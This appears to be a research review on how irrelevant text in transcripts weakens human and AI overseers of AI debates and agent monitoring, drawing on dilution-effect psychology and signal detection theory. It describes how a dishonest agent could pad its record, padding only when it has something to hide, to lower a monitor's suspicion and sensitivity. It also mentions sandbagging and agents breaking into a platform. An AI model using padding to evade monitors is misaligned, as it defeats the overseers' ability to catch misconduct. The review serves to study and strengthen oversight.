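# How Irrelevant Material Affects the Judgments of Human and AI Overseers

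## What irrelevant material should do to a judgment, and how it can do harm

An overseer is a person or another AI model that judges an AI system's answers, arguments or actions, usually from a transcript, the full written record of a debate between systems or of one system's work. Much of any transcript, such as asides, restatements, file listings and the output of routine commands, has no bearing on the question the overseer has to answer. A reader can in principle ignore all of it, but people often become less sure of good evidence when irrelevant details surround it, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Language models have their own problems with long or cluttered text. If irrelevant material makes oversight worse, ordinary long records are already a problem, and a dishonest AI system might have a reason to make its record longer.

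### Debate and monitoring

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. (A judge is an overseer that picks between answers or debaters, or scores an output.) Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

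Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. Strong debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so Irving and colleagues expect debates to be short even when the full set of relevant arguments is enormous. Debates played this way contain no padding, but it can appear when debaters play imperfectly or when judges respond to something other than the argument.

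Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with human debaters arguing about short stories that the judge could not read. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. The judge gave a probability for each answer throughout the debate and received a small scoring penalty for every extra round. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates, against 74% in "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the study found no difference between debate and consultancy. The benefit of debate may also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but its results cast doubt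 on whether debate helps weaker AI judges.

A monitor reads the record of an agent's work and flags misconduct. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Language models now commonly do the monitoring, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A flag can block an action before it does damage or, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, trigger automated safeguards or a human review. Some developers use several checks in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, automated investigation, and finally human responders.

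A monitor has no opposing debater to point out which parts of the record matter, and longer work produces a longer record. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR gave much of the reading to AI agents it considered often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one evaluation of AI research ability that generated almost 13 million tokens. Records that long will contain a lot of irrelevant text even if no one pads them.

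### What makes evidence diagnostic

Whether a piece of text ought to change a judgment depends on how probable that text is under the rival hypotheses. Suppose a monitor has to decide between M, that an agent sabotaged its task, and H, that it worked honestly. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence E is

P(E | M) / P(E | H),

the probability of seeing E if M is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

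odds of M after seeing E = odds of M before × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 favours M, and a ratio below 1 favours H. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. *Quantifying probative value*, a text on forensic evidence, compares ratios of 10 and 1,000,000. Both support the same side, but the larger one does so far more strongly. Evidence is diagnostic when its ratio differs from 1. Material with a ratio of exactly 1 is nondiagnostic and leaves the odds unchanged, because it multiplies them by 1.

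Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of sabotaging agents delete a certain log file and 3% of honest agents do, so the deletion has a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that a long installation listing appears in 60% of transcripts from each kind of agent, independently of the deletion. The probability of seeing both is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for a saboteur and 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018 for an honest agent. The ratio is still 10, and adding more such listings would not change it.

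*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment by the psychologist James Shanteau in which people departed from this rule. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. Participants saw beads drawn from one of the boxes without knowing which. The first two beads were white, which puts the probability of the mostly white box at about 84% if the boxes were equally likely at the outset. The next draws were two pairs, each with one white bead and one red. Such a pair has a likelihood ratio of (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 1, so the probability should have stayed at 84%. Participants' average estimate started too low, at 69.3%, then fell to 64.0% after the first pair and 60.6% after the second. The mathematics is clear, but the beads are an odd model of filler because each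 one carries information on its own and only the pair cancels out.

Fenton, Berger and colleagues point out in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value* that the rule holds only for certain pairs of hypotheses. It is safe when each hypothesis is the denial of the other. If the monitor instead compares sabotage with an innocent mistake, a fault in the agent's code may be equally probable under both. The fault then leaves the odds between them unchanged, but it makes both more likely relative to a third possibility, that nothing went wrong.

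An agent's decision to include padding can be evidence about its honesty, even if the content of the padding is irrelevant. For example, if dishonest agents write unnecessary paragraphs about file formats more often than honest agents do, then finding such a paragraph is weak evidence of dishonesty. Treating padding as neutral therefore assumes that honest and dishonest agents pad in the same way.

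### Filler, distractors and weak evidence

Filler is nondiagnostic text, and the simplest kind is plainly off topic. A reader who notices this can ignore it and lose only the time spent reading it.

Filler can also repeat what the overseer has already seen. A point may be strong evidence when it first appears, but repeating it adds nothing, because an author can copy a false sentence as easily as a true one. The danger is that the overseer will count it again. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move a judge from 50% to 75%, but a judge who counts it three times multiplies the odds by 27 and reaches 96%. By contrast, a second witness who independently reports the same thing does add new information.

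A distractor is irrelevant text that resembles relevant evidence. For example, an agent's record might include a command that opens a password file because the task required it. Honest and dishonest agents given that task would both run the command, so its ratio is 1, but a monitor that overlooks the instructions will assign it a much higher ratio. Distractors do harm when they are mistaken for relevant evidence, and a reader who pays closer attention to every line may misread more of them.

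Experiments on dilution often include evidence that is weak but still relevant. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a bank robbery trial. One witness is confident that she saw the defendant do it. Another had a poor view and can say only that the robber was a man of the defendant's height and race. That testimony rules out many other people, so it should raise belief in guilt a little, but people usually judge the defendant less likely to be guilty after hearing it. This is a worse error than losing confidence over filler, because the judgment moves in the wrong direction.

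Results from one kind of material do not necessarily apply to another, and the studies do not always separate them. In their own experiment, Hotaling and colleagues had people assign faces to one of two families, with the top and bottom halves of each face resembling a family to different degrees. Even a weak resemblance was evidence for a family, so the experiment tested the effect of weak evidence, not filler. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. In that study, 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side's case was wordier but also contained an additional supporting reason. If the wordier case persuaded more judges, the extra reason alone might explain the effect.

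### Four ways to do harm

Irrelevant material can make judgments less extreme, so that a judge who would have put 90% on the right answer puts 70% on it. This doesn't change the result if the judge only has to name a winner, but it matters if the probabilities set the rewards. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Under that rule, a losing debater who moves the judge from 90–10 to 70–30 still loses but improves their score from −3.32 to −1.74. The harm can be even greater with a monitor, because a case that drops below the monitor's threshold for acting goes unflagged.

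Irrelevant material can also make an overseer miss the decisive evidence altogether, rather than underweight it, because that evidence sits in one line out of many thousands. In the consultancies with human experts, Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the judges' errors to experts obscuring the relevant evidence. The figure covers concealment in general, not padding specifically, but it shows that keeping a judge away from the key passage is an effective way to mislead.

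Irrelevant material can also pull the overseer towards a wrong answer, probably through distractors and repetition. This effect has no natural limit. Dilution alone moves a judge towards uncertainty, but a misread distractor can move the judge past uncertainty to favouring the wrong answer.

Finally, an overseer may give undeserved credit for length. Liu and colleagues define verbosity bias as a tendency to favour longer responses whether or not the additional content improves them. This can happen even if no individual sentence is misleading. Verbosity bias can also offset dilution. Padding might make a strong argument less persuasive through dilution and more persuasive through verbosity bias, so when an experiment finds no overall effect of padding, two opposing effects of similar size may have cancelled out.

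### Less extreme is not the same as less accurate

A drop in confidence is sometimes an improvement. Michael and colleagues found that their judges were overconfident when they were most sure, and a little dilution would have brought their confidence in those judgments closer to their real rate of success. So the size of the drop does not show whether an overseer has become worse at the job. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how people and instruments pick out signals from noise, separates a drop in confidence from a loss of ability.

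The separation is easiest to see with a monitor that gives scores. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors, uses a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty, and suggests reading the score as the probability that the transcript contains something unethical. The operator then chooses a threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a transcript. Suppose the threshold is 70, and padding halves the distance of every score from 50. A transcript that would have scored 80 now scores 65 and isn't flagged. But because the padding leaves the order of the scores unchanged, lowering the threshold to 60 makes the monitor flag exactly the same transcripts as before.

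Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well an overseer tells bad cases from good ones wherever it sets its threshold. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of bad transcripts that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones it flags. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. If suspicion scores for good and bad transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres. The table shows two possible effects of padding on an overseer that starts at 90% hits and 10% false alarms.

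| Case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | False alarms after resetting to 90% hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 10% |
| Padding moves the threshold | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | about 10% |
| Padding destroys information | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | about 30% |

Both padded cases have the same hit rate, so they can't be distinguished by hits alone. Where the false-alarm rate is 2%, the overseer has become more reluctant to flag anything, and lowering its threshold restores its old performance almost exactly. The operator may even prefer the reluctance. Among 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain misconduct, the overseer catches 9 and raises 99 false alarms without padding, and catches 7 and raises about 20 with it. Where d′ has fallen to 1.81, no threshold restores the old performance, and the operator can get back to 90% hits only by accepting three times as many false alarms as before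 padding.

These figures are invented, but the starting point is realistic. When Hall and Thompson had AI models audit agent transcripts at a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest model caught around 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides its true abilities. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. They also found that trying harder to catch every case left them with more false alarms to sift through.

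Which of the two padded cases an operator faces depends on which agents pad. Suppose padding lowers a transcript's suspicion score by about three quarters of a standard deviation. If every transcript is padded, hits fall to 70% and false alarms to 2%, and resetting the threshold repairs the damage. If only the dishonest agents pad, only their scores fall. Hits drop to 70%, false alarms remain at 10%, and d′ falls to 1.81. An experimenter who pads all the transcripts equally could therefore correctly report that sensitivity was unchanged, even though an overseer would do worse against agents that pad only when they have something to hide.

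## The dilution effect in people and the rival explanations of it

In the bead experiment that James Shanteau published in 1975, participants made two errors. They raised their estimates too little after seeing the two white beads, then reversed nearly half of that increase as they saw the uninformative pairs. They ended at 60.6%, when the correct answer was still about 84%.

The second error does not always appear. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two later urn experiments. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) again found that nondiagnostic samples shifted beliefs towards 50%, but LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people who revised their beliefs step by step largely ignored neutral evidence. The competing explanations of dilution predict it under different conditions, so they also differ on whether it will affect someone reading a transcript.

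### From beads to descriptions of people

Most of the later research used descriptions of people. The best-known experiments are by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) and Zukier (1982). *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes a typical task, in which participants predicted a student's grade point average. Participants who knew only that the student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made strong predictions. When participants also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, they moved their predictions towards the average, sometimes dramatically.

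These researchers relied on opinion to decide what was irrelevant, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a fact about houseplants. Tetlock and Boettger followed the same procedure. They asked 45 students to rate about 100 facts, and counted a fact as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters said it had no value for the prediction. The facts that passed included that the student being described played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that the longest he had dated one person was two months. A second group confirmed that the facts still seemed useless when combined. A third confirmed that people did not read them as signs of an average student. This last check matters because anyone who takes tennis as a sign of an average student would be right to predict an average grade.

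These checks show what people believe is irrelevant, which may differ from what is equally probable under both hypotheses. The grade experiments also have no correct answer. Suppose participants predict a grade average of 3.7 for the student who studies 31 hours, and 3.4 once they hear about the plants. If the plants really are irrelevant, at least one of those predictions must be wrong, but the experiment can't show which.

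### Averaging

The simplest explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should accumulate them. In the averaging model, a reader gives each item a value on a scale and a weight, and the judgment is the weighted mean:

J = (w0·s0 + Σ wi·si) / (w0 + Σ wi).

Here J is the final judgment, s0 is the reader's starting impression and w0 is its weight. Each further item i has a value si and a weight wi.

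Suppose an averaging monitor starts with an impression of 0.5, halfway between honest and dishonest, with a weight of 1. It reads two incriminating items, each with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, so its judgment is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.77. It then reads three neutral items, each with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5. These add 0.75 to the numerator and 1.5 to the denominator, so the judgment falls to 3.05 / 4.5, or 0.68. By Bayes' rule, two independent items that would each justify 90% justify about 99% together, and the neutral items don't change that. The averaging monitor is therefore too cautious even before it reads the neutral items, and they make it more so.

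The same model reproduces Shanteau's results if a white bead counts as 1 and a red bead as 0, each with a weight of 1, and the starting impression of 0.5 has a weight of 3.2. The model then gives 69.2% after the two white beads, and 63.9% and 60.9% after the mixed pairs, all within half a percentage point of what participants reported. Because 3.2 was chosen to fit the data, the match is not an independent test, but it shows that one rule can produce both of the participants' errors.

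Averaging predicts that each piece of filler in a transcript lowers the monitor's judgment, though by less than the one before. With ten neutral items instead of three, the judgment falls to 0.60, and with a hundred it falls to 0.52. Neutral items have a value of exactly 0.5, so they can never bring it below 0.5. But a monitor may not regard routine work as neutral. If it reads ordinary file listings as mild signs of honesty, with a value of 0.2 each, ten of them lower the judgment to 0.41, and the monitor now thinks the agent is probably honest. Weak evidence of guilt would also lower the judgment. Adding a third incriminating item with a value of only 0.6 and a weight of 1 reduces the original judgment from 0.77 to 0.73.

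All of this depends on the weights, and the model does not explain where they come from. A reader who gives filler a weight of zero shows no dilution. The other explanations can be read partly as accounts of why people give filler any weight.

### Resets to even odds

Albertazzi and colleagues tested dilution using some clues that had no evidential value. Their 379 participants, at the University of Siena, tried to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. In each of ten rounds, they saw one clue, which had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the other suspect, and a 25% chance of naming neither. Participants knew these probabilities. A clue naming a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a clue naming neither had a ratio of 1. Participants gave a probability after each round and earned more money for accurate answers.

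A second group read the same story, but each irrelevant clue was replaced with an explicit message that there was no new information. A third group did an equivalent task with coloured balls from an urn, in which white balls were uninformative. The table shows how each group responded to signals that should not have changed their answers. The last column gives the share of participants whose answers best fitted a rule in which people learn from good evidence but return to 50% after an irrelevant signal.

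| Version of the task | Participants | Rounds in which belief changed | Average size of change | Fitted the reset rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 128 | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
| Balls from an urn | 139 | 63.6% | 10.3 points | 21.6% |
| Story with "no information" messages | 112 | 61.7% | 5.1 points | 8.9% |

Many of the changes in the first group were jumps to exactly 50%, sometimes from beliefs that had strongly favoured one suspect. The averaging model instead predicts that one neutral item will shift a judgment only part of the way towards the middle, and by less the more evidence came before it. A group average can hide the difference. If 100 readers are at 80%, and 30 jump to 50% while the other 70 don't move, the mean falls to 71%. That looks like mild dilution in everyone, though most readers were unaffected and the rest discarded everything they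 had learned.

The resets also seem to last. When a useful clue followed a reset, the story group's answers were on average 18.9 points away from where they would have been if participants had returned to their old belief and updated from there. Their answers were only 3.8 points from what Bayes' rule gives for someone starting again at 50%, a gap that was not statistically significant.

The reason for the resets is less clear. An extra clue may have made participants unsure how to interpret everything before it. Albertazzi and colleagues also consider aversion to ambiguity. Under their payment rule, an answer of 50% gives the best result in the worst case, so some participants may have chosen it because it was the safest answer. The experiment did not measure either of these directly.

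Albertazzi and colleagues estimated the effect of resets over a longer sequence by simulating people who reset as often as their participants did and otherwise followed Bayes' rule. The simulated readers of irrelevant clues needed a median of 17 signals to reach 80% confidence in one suspect, compared with 14 for those who got "no information" messages. They needed 74 signals to reach 95% confidence, compared with 42. Irrelevant material would therefore most delay an overseer that acts only when it is very sure.

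Resets and averaging predict different effects of the order of a transcript. Under the averaging formula, filler has the same effect whether it comes before or after the incriminating step. For a reader who resets, filler before the step has no effect because there is nothing yet to discard, but a single irrelevant passage after the step can erase its effect. Resets may also depend on how often the overseer gives an opinion. Participants had to state a belief after every signal, while a monitor that reads a whole record before giving one score has fewer occasions to reset.

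### Resemblance to a type

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained their results differently, using the representativeness heuristic proposed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People using this heuristic judge how likely an outcome is by how closely the case resembles it. Features that the case and the outcome share increase the resemblance, and other features reduce it. A student who studies 3 hours a week matches most people's picture of someone with poor grades. If the student also plays tennis and keeps plants, the match is worse, although neither hobby has anything to do with grades.

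If this is right, irrelevant details should weaken a prediction only when they make the match worse. Peters and Rothbart (2000) reached that conclusion in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, from two experiments in which adding nondiagnostic details could weaken the prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical the details were of the category. They concluded that Nisbett and colleagues had found dilution because the details used in that study made the student a poorer fit. The averaging model can explain a strengthened prediction only if readers give typical details a value on the same side as the real evidence, which means they don't treat those details as neutral.

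For transcripts, the direction of the error would depend on how the overseer pictures a misbehaving agent. Tidy notes and routine tests would make an agent look less like a saboteur and lower suspicion. Repeated failed commands or oddly named files might raise suspicion, even if honest agents produce them just as often. Irrelevant material that raises suspicion acts as a distractor, so on this account dilution and distraction come from the same process. However, Peters and Rothbart studied social categories, about which people have detailed stereotypes. Human reviewers may not have an equally settled picture of a dishonest AI agent, and without one, a detail has less to match or contradict.

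### The assumption that speakers are relevant

The philosopher Paul Grice described relevance as a maxim of conversation, one that speakers usually follow and listeners expect them to follow. An experimenter who mentions a student's plants therefore seems to imply that the plants matter. A participant who can't see why may conclude that the case is less clear than it looked and make a more cautious prediction. On this account, dilution is a reasonable response to a misleading experimenter, and it should disappear once people stop assuming that someone chose the details for them.

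Some experiments found that dilution disappears when people have reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation apply. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes a study by Tetlock and colleagues in which participants showed no dilution if they were told that the details about a person came at random from that person's history. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people positive or negative information about a product, with or without irrelevant additions. The additions weakened the effect of the useful information, except when the researchers gave participants reason to doubt that the conversational rules applied.

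Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, disputed this conversational interpretation. A reanalysis of Igou and Bless's data gave it weak support at best, and a meta-analysis of the available studies indicated that dilution occurs whether or not conversational norms are operating. A new experiment with 224 people gave the interpretation no support, and only participants with a high personal need for structure showed dilution. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), answered the criticisms and argued that this motivational explanation also has limits.

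Part of the difficulty is that a warning about irrelevant details can work in more than one way. It may stop people from assuming that the speaker is being relevant, but it also prompts them to sort useful details from useless ones, which could remove dilution whatever its cause. Milder warnings don't always work. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that they might or might not find the information useful, and that they could predict an average grade if they had no useful information. Participants who expected to have to justify their predictions still showed the dilution effect.

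The results from Siena are stronger evidence that dilution can happen without a misleading speaker. Participants knew that a random process chose the signals and that the irrelevant ones were equally likely whoever the thief was. Many reset their beliefs anyway, including some who saw only white balls. Irrelevant clues in a story impaired judgment more than messages with no content, so presentation still mattered. Perhaps people look for meaning in anything that resembles a clue, even when they know nobody selected it.

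Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used a court case to try to remove the experimenter from the conversation. They analysed the answers of 185 people who read a summary of a killing in Paris and estimated the probability that the defendant had assaulted the victim. Some then read that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs. Others also read that he walked with long strides and liked bright clothes. The threats alone raised belief in his guilt by about 9 points when the information had no named source, and by about 7 when it came from a witness. With the irrelevant details added, belief rose by 5 points when there was no named source and fell by 1 when there was a witness. Madsen and colleagues took this as dilution without a conversational cause.

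Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. The groups that read the irrelevant details happened to start with higher estimates. When the information had no named source, the two groups' final estimates were almost equal, at 69.9% and 69.2%, so most of the apparent dilution there comes from the difference in starting points. When there were witnesses, the irrelevant testimony always came from an unreliable one, which may have lowered confidence in the whole case. Participants could also still have assumed that whoever wrote the summary mentioned the clothes for a reason.

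In a second study, Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people how convinced a jury would be. When a reliable witness described the threats, participants expected jurors to put the probability of guilt at 71.6%. They expected 63.8% if an unreliable witness then added the irrelevant details. When the witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant details made no significant difference. Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution is stronger when the irrelevant material comes from an unreliable source. But in the swapped version, hearing about the threats from the unreliable witness had lowered the estimate of guilt from 64.2% to 56.1%, so there was no increase for the irrelevant details to dilute.

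Listeners' expectations of a speaker have a clearer effect when the evidence is weak but relevant. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* tested this with a game in which contestants present evidence to persuade a judge. Two thirds of the participants (485 people) expected a contestant to lead with the strongest evidence available, and weak evidence for a conclusion moved their beliefs in the opposite direction. This inference is sensible because if a contestant's best evidence is weak, the rest is presumably weaker.

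If the conversational account is right and the assumption of relevance is the main cause of dilution, filler should do more harm in speeches and summaries than in raw logs. A debater chooses every sentence of a speech, and an agent chooses what to put in its final summary, so an overseer can reasonably ask why each item is there. No one selects the output of a routine command in the same way, so on this account an overseer who knows that a program recorded everything automatically should be able to ignore most of it.

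That last prediction looks doubtful, because recognising that something is irrelevant does not always stop it from having an effect. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, studied people who were judging whether a product would deliver a particular benefit. Irrelevant information about the product weakened their belief that it would, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. People looking for confirmation may count anything that fails to confirm the benefit as slight evidence against it. A monitor searching for misconduct could similarly count each harmless step as a failure to find evidence. Asking the monitor to label the irrelevant steps would then not help much, because it would already have counted them. The "no information" messages in the Siena experiment were different, because participants who received them never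 saw the irrelevant clues.

### Evidence that is missing

Every explanation so far places the error in the judgment people make after they have seen the irrelevant material. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) found in five experiments that the error can instead lie in the judgment people make from the good evidence alone.

Participants had to work out which of two ice-cream shops a customer had visited. They saw the ice creams and cones that each shop had sold that day, and then what the customer was holding, which could be an ice cream, a cone or both. They judged how much more likely it was to have come from one shop than from the other. If one shop had sold six of an item and the other had sold two, the correct answer was 3 to 1. In some trials one part, such as the ice cream, favoured one shop, while the other part was equally common in both.

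Participants showed the usual dilution effect, making stronger judgments from the informative part alone than from that part combined with an uninformative one. Because the task had correct answers, Sanborn and colleagues could check each judgment separately. Participants were fairly accurate about the combination but overestimated the strength of the informative part when they saw it alone. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, an earlier report, describes the same pattern with simple visual stimuli.

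Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ice cream favours the first shop by 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A participant who sees only the ice cream says 3 to 1, or 75%. A participant who also sees the uninformative cone says 2 to 1, which is correct. Adding irrelevant material has lowered belief by 8 points, as in a standard dilution experiment, but it has made the judgment more accurate. A researcher who did not know the correct answer would wrongly report that the cone had harmed the judgment.

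Sanborn and colleagues explain this by proposing that people fill in missing evidence with biased guesses. Someone who sees an ice cream that suggests the first shop may guess that the unseen cone would suggest it too, and count that guess as evidence. Seeing the real cone, which favours neither shop, replaces the guess. This explanation fitted their results best. It also fits broader research on how people reason from incomplete evidence, such as *Sense-making under ignorance*, in which Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil used seven experiments to test whether people try to infer evidence they haven't seen.

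The grade experiments could have the same explanation. A participant who knows only that a student studies 3 hours a week may assume the student also misses lectures and hands in essays late, and so predict a very low grade. Hearing about the tennis and the plants replaces some of those assumptions with ordinary facts. Nisbett and colleagues would have seen a less extreme prediction whether the added details made it less or more accurate, and they had no true grades to check it against.

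Shanteau's result needs another explanation. His participants gave the two white beads too little weight from the start, and the neutral draws made their estimates even less accurate. The resets in Siena also made beliefs less accurate. In both experiments, people reported a belief, saw uninformative signals and then revised it. In the ice-cream task, by contrast, each judgment concerned a single object with one or two visible parts. Missing evidence seems the better explanation when an object or a person has obvious gaps to fill, while averaging or resetting seems better when signals arrive over time. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

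If an overseer fills in missing evidence, it is most likely to go wrong when it sees too little of a transcript. A reviewer who sees only the line in which an agent deleted a log file may assume the rest of the record is equally suspicious. Given the full record, the reviewer would see that nothing else was wrong and would correctly think misbehavior less likely. So if reviewers in an experiment are less suspicious of full transcripts than of short extracts, they may be overreacting to the extracts. Researchers can distinguish this from dilution only if they know which agents misbehaved.

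This account also predicts that padding a complete transcript should have very little effect, because the reader can see that nothing is missing and another file listing has no gap to fill. Averaging predicts that even the hundredth listing makes the judgment somewhat worse. A study could separate the two accounts by adding different amounts of filler to complete records and checking the overseer's probabilities against the truth.

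### When people combine evidence well

People sometimes combine weak and strong evidence correctly, and whether they do can depend on how the evidence is arranged. In the face-matching experiment by Hotaling and colleagues, 19 students saw some faces with the two halves aligned and others with one half shifted sideways. The students knew to treat the shifted halves as parts of a single face.

Students were right 91% of the time with normal faces and 87% with split ones. Hotaling and colleagues also compared accuracy on each whole face with accuracy on its stronger half alone. In normal faces, adding the second half raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. Shifting the halves sideways to make split faces reversed this effect, so that the second half lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Both effects are small. The harm was clearest when a split face paired a strong half with a weak one,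 and the benefit was clearest when a normal face combined two weak halves.

Hotaling and colleagues propose that people perceive a normal face as one thing and combine its parts automatically. With a split face, they have to switch attention between the halves, which amounts to averaging them. If one half alone justifies 80% confidence and the other justifies 60%, combining them by Bayes' rule gives 86%, while averaging them gives 70%, which is worse than ignoring the weaker half. Slower responses also showed slightly more dilution, as expected if deliberate comparison causes it, although harder faces may simply take longer.

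A person reading a transcript is much more like the students who saw split faces. The relevant steps may be thousands of lines apart, and the reader has to remember each one and combine them deliberately. If Hotaling and colleagues are right about the cause, long records encourage the kind of thinking in which weak evidence dilutes strong evidence, and an overseer who saw the same steps side by side would do better. But applying this result to transcripts is a big stretch, since the students were judging faces they saw for two seconds. Both halves of those faces also carried real evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether bringing the relevant steps together would protect a reader from pure filler.

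## Accountability, experience and time pressure: evidence from auditors and others

The experiments described so far tested volunteers, most of whom had no training in the judgment they were making and would never have to defend it. Professional reviewers of AI transcripts would be trained, and a manager might question their conclusions. Paying people for accurate answers did not prevent dilution in the Siena experiment, but training, accountability or a deadline might. Most of the evidence on these factors comes from financial auditors, who, like monitors, look for rare misconduct in large records.

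### Students who expected to explain their judgments

Tetlock's earlier studies had found that people often judge better when they expect to justify their views to someone whose opinions they don't know. They rely less on first impressions, pay more attention to conflicting evidence and are less overconfident. These improvements correct errors that come from using too little information. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that the same effort to use more information would make judgments worse when much of it was irrelevant.

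Each of their 160 students predicted the grade average of a student named Robert and rated, from 1 to 11, how likely a psychotherapy patient named David was to be a child abuser. Some students received only useful facts, such as Robert's hours of study or David's violent fantasies and drinking problem. Others also received irrelevant facts (David likes to tell jokes and once hurt his back skiing), more facts pointing the same way, or facts pointing the other way. Before the students read anything, the researchers told half of them that they would be interviewed on tape afterwards and promised the other half that nobody could trace their answers. The useful facts pointed to a high prediction for some students and a low one for others, which made 16 groups of 10 students.

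The table shows how far the average prediction was from the midpoint, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 for David. Each figure combines two groups, totaling 20 students.

| Facts received | Grades, unaccountable | Grades, accountable | David, unaccountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
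| With contradicting facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With more supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved the unaccountable students' grade predictions for Robert 45% of the way to the average, and the accountable students' predictions 82% of the way. For David, the figures were 38% and 82%. The accountable students' predictions for Robert moved almost as close to the average after they read irrelevant facts as after they read facts that contradicted the evidence.

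When given only useful facts, accountable students made predictions at least as extreme as everyone else's, and when given more supporting facts, they made more extreme ones, so they were not simply being cautious. They used more of whatever information they had but didn't get better at telling which of it was useful.

The students' notes show how they used the trivia. One thought Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months, and that this would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness suggested he was superficial. A third decided that playing sports meant he had a lot of energy and would do well. Two coders rated how complex the notes were. When irrelevant facts were present, accountable students wrote more complex notes, and students with more complex notes made more moderate predictions. Adjusting for complexity weakened the link between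 accountability and moderate predictions, from a correlation of −0.36 to −0.21 for grades, so complexity explains only part of the effect.

The readers of these notes had turned plain filler into a distractor by supplying a meaning for it. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear if nobody could connect the extra material to the question, as with news of methane storms on Jupiter, but they did not test this. Most filler in an agent's transcript would concern the same job as the important steps, so a determined reader could probably find a connection.

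### Fraud judgments and accountability

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are accurate, which includes judging the risk that managers have falsified them. They also read about payroll, stock and taxes for other parts of the audit, much of which is irrelevant to fraud.

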